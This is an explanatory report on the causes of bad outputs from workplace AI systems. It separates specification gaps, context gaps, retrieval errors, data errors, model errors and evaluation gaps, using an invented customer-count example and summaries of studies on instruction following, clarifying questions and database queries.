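# Why AI systems used at work produce bad outputs: instructions, context, data and testing

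## What is a bad output at work, and where can it come from?

Companies, public bodies and charities use AI systems to answer customers, search internal documents, query databases and carry out office tasks such as drafting letters or sending emails. Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text until it is good at predicting which piece is likely to come next. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a framework from the Canadian bank CIBC, notes that this training does not explicitly reward factual accuracy, so a model can produce a sentence that is likely and fluent but false.

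General training also gives a model little or no information about a particular company's customers, contracts and internal rules, so the company has to supply it when someone asks a question. A wrong answer may come from the model, but it may also come from a badly worded request, a search that returned an old document, or customer records that were already false, which a better model would not correct.

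### The standard an output has to meet

A bad output is an answer, document or action that the organisation would reject if it knew all the relevant facts. A wrong figure is therefore a bad output even if nobody notices the error, but a manager's dislike of a correct figure doesn't make it bad.

Quality management has long used a similar standard. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the field's international vocabulary, defined a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary page *Requirement* reproduces this wording and notes that "generally implied" covers custom and common practice. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005 (ISO 9000)* defines quality as the degree to which a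 thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. By these definitions, an output can follow every written instruction and still be poor if it breaks an unwritten custom.

An output can also be true and still be bad. Suppose a director needs a figure for the company's financial quarter to put in a board paper, and receives a correct figure for the calendar quarter. The board paper will then be wrong. Computer engineers recognised such failures well before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two ways for a service to fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

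The standard can be hard to apply because, according to the notes to the 2015 definition, different interested parties can generate requirements. A sales team and a finance team, for example, may not reject the same outputs. Applying the standard "the organisation would reject it" therefore depends on somebody having the authority to decide what the organisation needs. Where nobody does, people can disagree about whether an output was bad before they even start looking for its cause.

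### The path of one request

In an invented example, the sales director of a software subscription company asks the company's internal assistant, "How many customers did we lose last quarter?"

Before she types anything, the system already has instructions from the company's developers that set out what the assistant is for, which sources it may use and how it should reply. The system adds her eight-word question to these instructions. It then searches the company's documents for relevant passages, perhaps a page of the reporting handbook on how to count customers, and adds them to the model's input with her question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The handbook contains rules but no figures, so the system also queries the customer database for closed accounts. The model receives all of this as text and produces an answer. A few lines of code may then confirm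 that the reply contains a number, a second model may score it, or a colleague may look it over. Then the director reads the reply and pastes the figure into her board paper.

Many workplace systems handle such a request with an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools such as search, databases or email. For example, the model outputs a search query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then outputs a database query. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer. Each step builds on the text of earlier steps, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. The full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results, is called a trace. It shows what the model received, so a rule that exists only in the finance manager's memory won't appear in it.

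The origin of a bad output can lie a long way from the place where it shows. Avižienis and colleagues use three words for this. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of the trouble, an error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault can also lie dormant. If the company's database has lost the connection between an old account and its replacement, the defect may do no harm for years, until a director asks how many customers left. (In names such as "data error" and "model error" the word is looser, and stands for something nearer to their "fault".)

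### Five direct causes

One way to separate the causes is to ask, for each bad output, what would have had to differ for it to be right.

A specification gap occurs when the instructions omit, contradict or state ambiguously something that the requester or the organisation wanted. Clearer instructions, in either the developers' standing text or the user's own message, would have fixed it. These gaps are common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat window and included all of the detail only 34% of the time. A gap does not always produce a bad output. Models often meet requirements that nobody stated, but they do so inconsistently, according to *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), so the same vague request can work one day and fail the next.

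A context gap occurs when a task requires a fact about the situation that people in the organisation knew but that the system could not have unless someone supplied it. The category excludes facts that nobody knew, since it would otherwise cover any missing information. If nobody in the company has ever established why customers leave, for example, adding context won't produce the answer, and the system should say that the information is missing.

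In a retrieval error, the needed material was in a connected store, but the search step did not deliver it or delivered the wrong item. The search has to return something else, but nobody has to write or correct any material. In a data error, the delivered material was false, out of date, contradictory or mislabelled, so a good output would have required different records.

A model error is a bad output that the model produces despite adequate instructions, context and data. Nobody can safely identify one from the output alone, because those inputs must be checked too.

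Retrieval errors can be hard to tell apart from data errors and context gaps. An outdated document in the model's input counts as a data error if the store held only the old version or marked it as current. If the current version was in the same store and properly marked, the search returned the wrong document, so it is a retrieval error. When the model lacks a fact, the label depends on where the fact was. A rule that the search missed in a connected handbook is a retrieval error, while a rule that somebody knew but hadn't written down is a context gap.

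Several changes might each have prevented the bad output. The director could have named the quarter she meant, or the model could have responded with a question about which one to use. It is therefore fair to object that the model made an error by choosing a quarter without checking. By convention, the definitions attribute a bad output to a gap in the inputs if those inputs left the right answer open, even when a system that requested clarification would have avoided the harm. This convention is useful because it identifies something the organisation can change itself. It also somewhat understates the model's part in the failure, so someone comparing two models for purchase would have good reason to record separately which of them responds with clarifying questions.

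A bad output can have more than one cause. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults. Pesaranghader and Li say they do not use their list of causes to attribute each error to a single one.

### What is wanted and what is the case

Specification gaps and context gaps are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the model lacked something that a person could have told it. The missing information is about what is wanted in a specification gap, and about the facts of the situation in a context gap.

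The distinction comes from requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a program has to achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson borrowed two terms from grammar in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". As the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises them, an indicative statement describes the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and an optative statement describes the world as people would like it to be because of the machine. Requirements are optative, while domain knowledge, meaning the relevant facts about the setting, is indicative.

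This gives a usable test, which is whether the statement would still be true if nobody had asked the system the question. The number of accounts that closed in a given month doesn't depend on whether the director asks, whereas her wanting the financial quarter, on this occasion and for this purpose, is a fact only about her request.

Company rules can be hard to classify as facts or wishes. If finance always leaves trial accounts out when it counts customers, that rule is a fact about how the company works, even though somebody once decided it. A new employee would learn it in the first week. In Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, it belongs with definitions, which describe one term by means of others, because it is part of how the company defines "customer". If the system lacks the rule, that is a context gap. If the company normally counted trial accounts, and the director wanted them left out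 just this once but didn't say so, that would be a specification gap.

The right label for a misread "quarter" also depends on the firm. If the firm always uses the word for the financial quarter, a system that lacks that convention has a context gap. In the invented company, the board works by financial quarters and the sales team by calendar quarters, so only the director knows which she meant. The distinction is often less clear in real offices, where some teams may follow a practice that others don't know about, and two careful people may well choose different labels. The label still matters because the repairs differ. Adding the trial rule to the handbook supplies it for every later question about customers, whereas a director has to explain what she means each time it is in doubt.

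### The lost customers, counted six ways

In the financial quarter the director has in mind, 480 of the invented company's accounts closed. Of these, 60 were trials, which the company's rule excludes. Another 20 belonged to customers who renewed under new account numbers and so never left. The two groups do not overlap, so the right answer is 480 − 60 − 20 = 400. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest in order.

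| What happened | Calculation | Answer | Direct cause | What would have had to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff know the trial rule, but no connected store contains it | 480 − 20 | 460 | Context gap | Someone supplies the rule |
| The database does not link the 20 renewals to the old accounts | 480 − 60 | 420 | Data error | The records contain the links |
| The search returns a superseded rule that also excludes 90 newer accounts | 480 − 60 − 20 − 90 | 310 | Retrieval error | The search returns the current rule |
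| The request does not say which kind of quarter, and the system counts the calendar quarter | A separate count over other dates | 350 | Specification gap | The instructions name the financial quarter |
| All the material is present and correct, and the model subtracts wrongly | 480 − 60 − 20, miscalculated | 410 | Model error | The model subtracts correctly |

All five wrong answers are plausible, and 350 is the correct figure for the calendar quarter. The label depends on how the answer was produced, which the number alone doesn't show. An answer of 460 would also result if the trial rule was in the handbook but the search missed it, or if the model received the rule but failed to apply it. Identifying the cause takes evidence from inside the run, and sometimes from outside it.

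Two causes can also act together. If the system lacks the trial rule and the renewals are unlinked, it subtracts nothing from the total and answers 480. Supplying only the rule brings the answer to 420, and linking only the records brings it to 460. Both repairs are needed to reach the correct answer of 400, so a wrong answer after one repair doesn't mean that the repair was pointless.

### Why nobody caught it

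A separate category, the evaluation gap, explains how the figure got as far as the board paper. An evaluation gap exists when the tests before or during use do not sample the real work, or do not measure what matters in it, so a fault goes unnoticed. The gap does not produce the bad output. Closing the gap would give somebody a reason to repair the instructions, but the system would still return 350 until they did.

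Suppose that before launch the company tested its assistant on fifty questions, all with exact dates, and scored each reply only on whether it contained a number in the right format. No test question included an ambiguous quarter, and the scoring would not have caught a wrong count anyway. The direct cause of the director's 350 is then a specification gap, but there is also an evaluation gap, and the company needs to fix both.

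Manufacturers make the same separation when they investigate defects. ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D* describes a problem-solving method common in the car industry. In its fourth step, the team identifies every cause that could explain why the problem occurred, and also identifies why it went unnoticed at the time. The engineering company Siemens calls these the "occur cause path" and the "escape cause path". The parallel is not exact, because a factory inspector can examine the very part that the customer will receive, whereas tests before launch examine earlier outputs than the one the director receives. Only a check on the reply itself, during use, resembles the factory's final inspection. Such checks can also fail. Avižienis and colleagues describe how a detecting mechanism can raise a false alarm, or give no alarm when the service has failed. The format check in the invented company failed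 in the second way.

An evaluation gap exists when the test sample left out some part of the real work, or when the score measured something other than what the organisation cared about. A bad output can reach a user without such a gap, because a sensible test on a fair sample of the work can miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand requests.

### How a published taxonomy divides the same ground

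*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Security Research, classifies failures differently. It lists fifteen ways in which applications built on language models fail, five for each of three stages of the system: inside the model, before it generates anything, and afterwards in the surrounding software. The taxonomy is conceptual and doesn't include counts of how often each failure occurs.

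| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | False statements (hallucination); self-contradiction; plans that stall or loop; overconfidence; failure to follow the constraints of the task |
| Input and context | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts; instructions that an attacker has hidden in the input (prompt injection); loss of earlier text; unfamiliar subject matter; conflicting instructions |
| System and operation | Wrong tool calls; failures of the tools themselves; communication breakdowns between agents; outputs that break business rules; loss of quality through cost-cutting |

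Much of this maps easily onto Vinay's fifteen modes. The answer of 350 falls under ambiguous prompts. The answer of 460 breaks a business rule, although that mode would also include a model that had the rule and did not apply it, which is a different problem that the company would have to fix differently. The answers of 310 and 420 have no obvious match, because none of the modes is specifically about a search that returns the wrong document or about company records that are false. Prompt injection, where an attacker causes the problem, and database outages do not fit well under any of the five direct causes. Vinay discusses evaluation in a separate section, not as one of the fifteen modes.

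Vinay also says that teams often mistake confusion caused by an ambiguous prompt for bad reasoning, and blame the model for the effects of contradictory instructions or a failing tool. Vinay gives no figures for this. A scheme based on repairs should make such mistakes less likely, because it requires the investigator to check the instructions, the search and the records before blaming the model.

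*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) helps explain why such schemes differ. It distinguishes individual observed failures, the categories researchers choose to group them, the underlying failure modes that nobody can observe directly, and the interventions engineers can make, such as adding a document search or a program that does the arithmetic. Vinay's modes are researcher-chosen categories, and many describe what a failure looks like, such as an agent looping or a text contradicting itself. The five direct causes are closer to interventions, so they lose some of this detail. An agent that loops and an agent that subtracts wrongly may both count as model errors, but an engineer would need to look for quite different signs to detect them.

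Pesaranghader and Li sort the causes of false output into model, data and context, but they use "data" and "context" differently from the scheme above. By "data" they mean mainly the text on which developers trained the model, whereas a data error in the invented company is a fault in its customer records. Their "context" includes vague prompts as well as irrelevant or conflicting documents from a search, so a count of context failures under their headings could group 350, 460 and 310 together.

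## What happens when the instructions leave something out?

In the invented software company, the assistant counted customers over the calendar quarter because the director's question did not say which kind of quarter she meant. Instructions can contain an ambiguous term, like the director's, but they can also omit a requirement or contain two that conflict. Sometimes the instructions are fine but the model does not follow them, which can produce the same kind of output.

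### Four faults that look alike

When instructions leave out a requirement, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Suppose an HR manager asks an AI system to summarize the year's exit interviews, and she plans to send the summary to every team leader. She wants the names left out but doesn't say so, and the summary names everyone.

An instruction can include a term that has more than one reading. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, give the example "List top customers", where "top" could refer to revenue or to a count. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) has a finance example, in which a user asks for an operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can set against later profits for tax) and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Models often choose one reading and answer without mentioning the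 other. Vague wording may be worse than leaving the detail out, because a missing detail may be easier to notice. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions.

Instructions can conflict when two people write different parts of the same prompt (the text that a model receives as its instructions). In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) print the instructions for an IT support assistant. One rule requires the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to any request outside IT support. That rule conflicts with a general template, which the researchers added to every assistant's instructions and which requires a different reply to out-of-scope requests: "I am sorry I cannot answer your query with my current capability."

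These three faults are specification gaps. The fourth is a model error, which Tripathi and colleagues saw when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not format their replies in HTML, the markup language of web pages, although the instructions explicitly required it.

People can easily mistake this model error for a specification gap. Someone who sees only the badly formatted reply may add a line about HTML to a prompt that already has one. Vinay describes the opposite mistake, in which teams blame the model when the prompt was ambiguous. Teams can avoid both mistakes by looking for the requirement in the instructions the model actually received. If it is there, is clear and doesn't conflict with anything else, adding instructions is unlikely to be the main fix.

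### Requirements that nobody stated

People leave most of what they want unsaid when they talk to colleagues, and usually get it anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well this works with language models.

The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, 60 in all. Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the rest by brainstorming possible failures or examining the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept any that at least one person had marked. The list therefore includes requirements that many users would not care about.

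Each test prompt omitted 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement was omitted equally often. For each requirement, they built an automated validator to check whether an output met it. The validator was either a short program or a second language model with an evaluation plan. A human reviewer examined 1,095 of the validators' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

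Across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The paper calls this guessing the requirement, and the rate depended heavily on what kind of requirement it was:

| Type of requirement | Share guessed when unstated |
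|---|---|
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition, such as a weather warning | 22.9% |

Developers often tell a model to do things it would do anyway. The requirements they most need to state are those that apply only in certain situations. These are also the easiest to overlook, because a developer who tries a prompt on a few examples may never see those situations.

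The paper quantifies this difficulty. Let r be the share of examples to which a requirement applies, v the share of those in which the output violates it, and n the chance that the developer notices a violation. Each example then reveals the problem with probability r × v × n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer has to read log(0.05) / log(1 − rvn) examples. If a requirement applies to a fifth of examples, fails in half of those and is always noticeable, rvn is 0.1 and the developer has to read about 29 examples, which few people do after every change to a prompt.

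A model that meets an unstated requirement may also stop doing so when the prompt or the model changes. Across test prompts that included different sets of requirements, the success rate for a given requirement varied more than twice as much when it was unstated as when it was stated. The researchers also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to see how updates affected the results. Most updates changed little or improved the results, but success rates fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be skimmable when the prompt did not ask for this. A supplier's update could therefore remove a behaviour that a company's staff relied on, even if nobody at the company had changed the prompt.

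### The limits of writing better prompts

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. The researchers tested prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

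Part of the fall came from conflicts between requirements. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than five points. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow interfered with the request to describe the error handling. Success also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

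An average of 85% may be too low if an organisation rejects any output that misses a single requirement. If an output had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of the 19 requirements, it would have a less than 5% chance of meeting them all (0.85¹⁹). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration of how quickly small shortfalls add up.

The advice to "write better prompts" has limits, because each added line can weaken the effect of the others. If a company adds a twentieth requirement to fill a gap in its instructions, the model may then ignore the twelfth. That new failure is a model error, since the prompt included the twelfth requirement, but the practical fix may be to shorten the prompt or divide the work into separate steps.

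Models seem more likely to meet a requirement in a crowded prompt than one that nobody wrote down. When the researchers repeated their experiment on health advice and lesson planning, models met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and unstated ones 59.5%. Even with 19 requirements in the prompt, the success rate in those tasks was 78.5%. The comparison between 78.5% and 59.5% is rough because the figures come from different sets of prompts.

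Choosing what to include is difficult. The researchers wrote a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state, leaving out those that the model met by default. With Llama 3.3, it raised average success by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%. Such a search needs a separate test for every requirement, including the omitted ones, and someone has to repeat it when the model changes. An office worker writing a single request can't do this, though a team that maintains a customer service assistant could.

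It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to models released in 2026, because the newest models in the study date from 2025 and later ones may well follow longer lists. The repeat on two further tasks and a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash did show the same general pattern. The prompts were also synthetic, and the study did not observe developers at work.

### Counting broken instructions in enterprise use

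Tripathi and colleagues used instructions closer to those of a real business. All three work at Yellow.ai, which sells AI agents for customer service, and they took 600 queries from the company's internal benchmark. They gave each model one of five sets of instructions, for roles such as IT support or teacher support, along with passages that a document search might return. The instructions covered tone, length, format and subject matter. Claude Sonnet 4 then listed the rules that each answer broke.

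The study compares 12 models in 13 configurations, because it tests Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. GPT-5 had the fewest violations at 660 (about 1.1 per query), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most at 1,330 (about 2.2 per query). Claude Sonnet 4 had 731, GPT-4.1 had 782 and DeepSeek R1 had 1,061.

An answer can be factually right and still break the rules. GPT-4.1 mini answered 86% of queries correctly, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4, but had 1,077 violations. A company that tested only for accuracy would see no difference between the two. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, both run without extended reasoning, had fewer violations than the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, so the paper's table does not support its conclusion that reasoning models consistently follow instructions better.

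These counts reflect more than model error. The judge was told to identify implicit rules as well as explicit ones, so some violations may be of requirements that nobody had stated. A model that used either of the two incompatible refusal sentences also broke the rule requiring the other. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models being judged. The researchers chose it because its verdicts agreed well with those of human evaluators on part of the data, but they acknowledge that an automated judge can introduce bias. The ranking of models is therefore more informative than the totals, though it deserves some caution where the gaps are small.

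### When a system should ask

No prompt can anticipate every request, so a system will sometimes have to guess what the user meant or ask. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the trouble it would cause, is greater than the trouble of asking.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant's best guess about which quarter the director means is wrong. Correcting a board paper would cost £500 in staff time, and answering a question would cost £2 of the director's time. The expected cost of guessing is 0.3 × £500 = £150, far more than the cost of asking, so the assistant should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.4%, which is £2 divided by £500. If a colleague wanted the figure out of curiosity and a mistake would cost £5, the expected cost of guessing would be £1.50, which is less than £2. The assistant should then guess, and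 ideally state which quarter it used.

The rule is a special case of a calculation from decision theory called the value of information, which dates from the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the benefit of action a if she does. The best the system can do without asking is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

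For each possible answer to a question, the system works out the probabilities it would hold after hearing that answer and the value of the best action under those probabilities. It then averages these values, weighting each by how likely the answer is. The value of the question is this average minus V(b). The system asks the question when this value exceeds c, the cost of asking.

The simple rule follows if a right action has a benefit of 0 and a wrong one has a benefit of −C. If the best guess is wrong with probability p, V(b) = −pC. An answer that removes all doubt brings the expected loss to 0, so the question is worth pC. If the answer leaves a chance q of error, the question is worth (p − q)C. For example, if C is £500 and the director's reply reduces the risk from 30% to 10%, asking is worth £100. A question she can't answer doesn't reduce the risk, so it is worth nothing, however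 uncertain the system was.

The calculation also helps the assistant choose which question to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) selects questions by how much the answer should improve the result, rather than how much uncertainty it removes. For example, the assistant may be very unsure whether the director likes her figures in bold, but the answer would hardly improve the board paper.

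Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A common alternative is to have the model ask a question whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

The method's weak point is that the language model itself estimates how likely each meaning is, and it can give a high probability to the wrong one. If it gave the financial quarter a chance of only 0.1%, the calculation would value the question at 50p and the assistant would not ask. The guessing games also supplied a list of possible answers, such as 100 animals, but an office request rarely comes with a list of possible meanings.

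### How much of the loss asking recovers

Researchers measure how much asking questions helps by taking tasks that agents can complete, removing some of the information, and comparing the results with and without a chance to ask. Pu and colleagues did this with 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks, using a second language model to play the user and supply the missing details when asked. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as search and databases, each altered task corresponds to one original, so the results show how much of the lost performance the agents recovered. The success rates below are the percentage of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts.

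| Model | Complete instructions | Information removed, no questions | Information removed, questions allowed | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 43% |

The paper gives two different gains for a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, which imply that it recovered either 48% or 57% of the loss. Asking questions therefore recovered roughly half of the loss, even though the simulated user could supply everything that was missing.

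We can learn little about ordinary work from the size of the initial loss, because the researchers chose original tasks that strong models could complete, and chose half of these altered tasks because agents had always failed them without the missing information. Some of the removed details were also facts, such as which database holds a table, so leaving them out is closer to a context gap than to a specification gap.

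A study of software repair had similar results. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 descriptions of real software faults. They then compared agents given the full description, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user they were required to question. In the third group, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

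These percentages measure how much of its full performance an agent reaches when it can ask questions, not how much of the loss it recovers. If an agent solves 60 tasks with full descriptions, 40 with short ones and 50 when it can ask, it reaches 83% of its full performance but recovers only half of what it lost. The comparison also somewhat favours asking, because the simulated user could tell agents which files to change, and the full description did not always do so.

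Results are much worse when a task has several gaps and the agent must find them all. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each task contained several pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, some of which agents could discover only during the work. Models completed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask a human. The test was strict because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, but a real task with three unclear points may also fail if one is left unresolved.

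### How often models ask, and when

Without encouragement, the agents that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested almost never asked questions. When the instructions mentioned that questions were possible, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions about 44% of the shortened descriptions, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked none about 97%. Telling the agents that questions were critical to success reduced Claude Sonnet 4's figure to 18%, with few unnecessary questions. The same encouragement led Llama 3.1 to also ask questions about 93% of the complete descriptions, and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" may help with one model, do nothing with another, and prompt needless questions from a third.

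Later models ask more questions, but how often they ask depends on the setting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accountancy firm PwC, reports on 300 sessions using altered tasks from TheAgentCompany, the benchmark Pu and colleagues also used. The benchmark simulates a software company with office work such as finance and HR. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

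| Model | Office tasks (Gulati and colleagues) | Office tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Code repair (Pu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The order of the models is stable, but how often they ask varies, even on the same kind of office work, for which the two teams used different tasks and set-ups. A company therefore can't safely apply any single rate to its own system. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but its rate of 52% is not excessive in itself, because all their tasks lacked information. An agent could, however, have worked out some of the missing details.

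Asking more questions does not always help. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed only 3% of the PwC sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.2's questions were worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, also found that performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more, while the burden on the user grew.

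Agents do respond to information about the user's time. Pu and colleagues added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions that described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. The model then asked 124 questions over 300 runs, down from 186. The gain from asking also fell, from 23.3 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. A company that tells its assistant not to bother people should expect it to guess wrong more often.

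The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. In their main experiment, they supplied the missing information at fixed points in the run instead of waiting for agents to ask. On MCP-Atlas, agents completed 80% of tasks when they knew the goal from the start and 40% when they never learned it. They completed 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it made no difference. Details about which data to use lost their value more gradually. In the PwC sessions where models asked unprompted, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is late for a question about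 the goal.

The abstract of the PwC paper goes further and claims that an agent does worse with an answer after the midpoint than with no answer. The code-repair results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The groups were small, some with only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages matter less than the general advantage of knowing the goal early.

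An AI system can ask early and still ask few questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. In the lost-customers example, the system would ask the director which quarter she wants before starting the count, and look up the closed accounts itself.

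## What happens when the system lacks knowledge that staff have?

In the invented software company, the director could have told the assistant which quarter she meant. Finance also leaves trial accounts out of its customer counts, but she could have mentioned that rule only if she knew about it. The assistant had no particular reason to ask, because nothing in her question or the database suggests that such a rule exists.

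### Three ways to lose a fact

Sometimes staff know things that nobody has written down. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes this problem in software teams at large companies, where some conventions are unwritten habits. An agent breaks one convention, an engineer corrects it, and the next attempt breaks another. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, notes that most of the burden falls on senior engineers and that new employees go through the same cycle.

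In other cases somebody has recorded the fact, but in a system that the assistant can't reach. For example, a salesperson may promise a discount on a recorded call when the company has connected the assistant only to its contract database. Old database queries can also contain such facts. If an analyst left trial accounts out of last year's count, that rule will be in the query. *BIRD-History* (2026), a benchmark of database questions, tests whether systems can recover such rules from past queries. Four existing systems improved when they could use those queries.

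A system can also receive a fact and then lose it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's record of a long task approaches this limit, the surrounding software often replaces the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the trial rule, the model no longer has it. The model can also overlook facts in text that is still there. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that performance falls sharply as text accumulates, an effect researchers call context rot.

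The three cases need different repairs. Someone has to write down the unwritten rule, connect the missing system, or keep important text intact when the software summarises. More documentation would not help if the agent had read the rule but lost it during summarising.

### Why a guess looks like an answer

When a system lacks a fact, its reply rarely shows that anything is missing. Models produce likely text, and most business questions have a likely answer, which may come from general training or from the closest available record. Many companies would count every closed account as a lost customer, so a system without the trial rule is likely to do the same. If the director asked about a customer's discount and the contract had a discount field containing 0, the assistant would probably reply that there was none. It would need some sign that the contract was incomplete before it could say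 that information was missing.

The director then sees "460 customers", which looks just as reliable as the correct 400. She can't notice that the assistant didn't apply the trial rule if she doesn't know the rule herself. Even if she knows it, she may assume that the assistant applied it, as a colleague in finance would have.

### A controlled test with database questions

Researchers can measure the effect of a missing fact using text-to-SQL systems, which turn an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. BIRD, a large benchmark for these systems, pairs most of its questions with a sentence of outside knowledge from an expert. For a question about accounts with "weekly issuance", the sentence gives the Czech phrase the database uses for them, "POPLATEK TYDNE". Researchers can run the same model on the same questions with and without these sentences and compare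 the results.

Older systems depended heavily on the outside knowledge supplied with questions in the BIRD benchmark. In *SEED*, Yun and Lee (2025) found that GPT-4 with the DAIL-SQL prompting method answered 35.46% of questions correctly without this knowledge and 56.32% with it. GPT-4o with another method, RSL-SQL, improved from 54.50% to 65.78%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports a system that matches human accuracy on expert-checked versions of the benchmark. The human score on BIRD's own leaderboard, 92.96%, comes from data engineers and students who also had the outside knowledge.

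The gap remains in a more recent comparison. *AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) moved 21 of the databases and 3,186 questions to MongoDB, which stores data as documents instead of tables. It tested eight models, five of which are shown in the table. An answer counted as correct if it had the right rows and values, even with extra fields.

| Model | Without the knowledge | With the knowledge | Gain in points |
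|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.92% | 37.07% | 12.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.51% | 62.46% | 17.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.71% | 64.72% | 17.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.01% | 67.86% | 15.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.38% | 70.34% | 12.96 |

A user could not have noticed this difference by checking whether the queries ran, because Claude Opus 4.5's queries ran without an error 98.27% of the time with or without the knowledge. Without it, about 41% of all questions led to a query that ran normally but returned a result scored as wrong.

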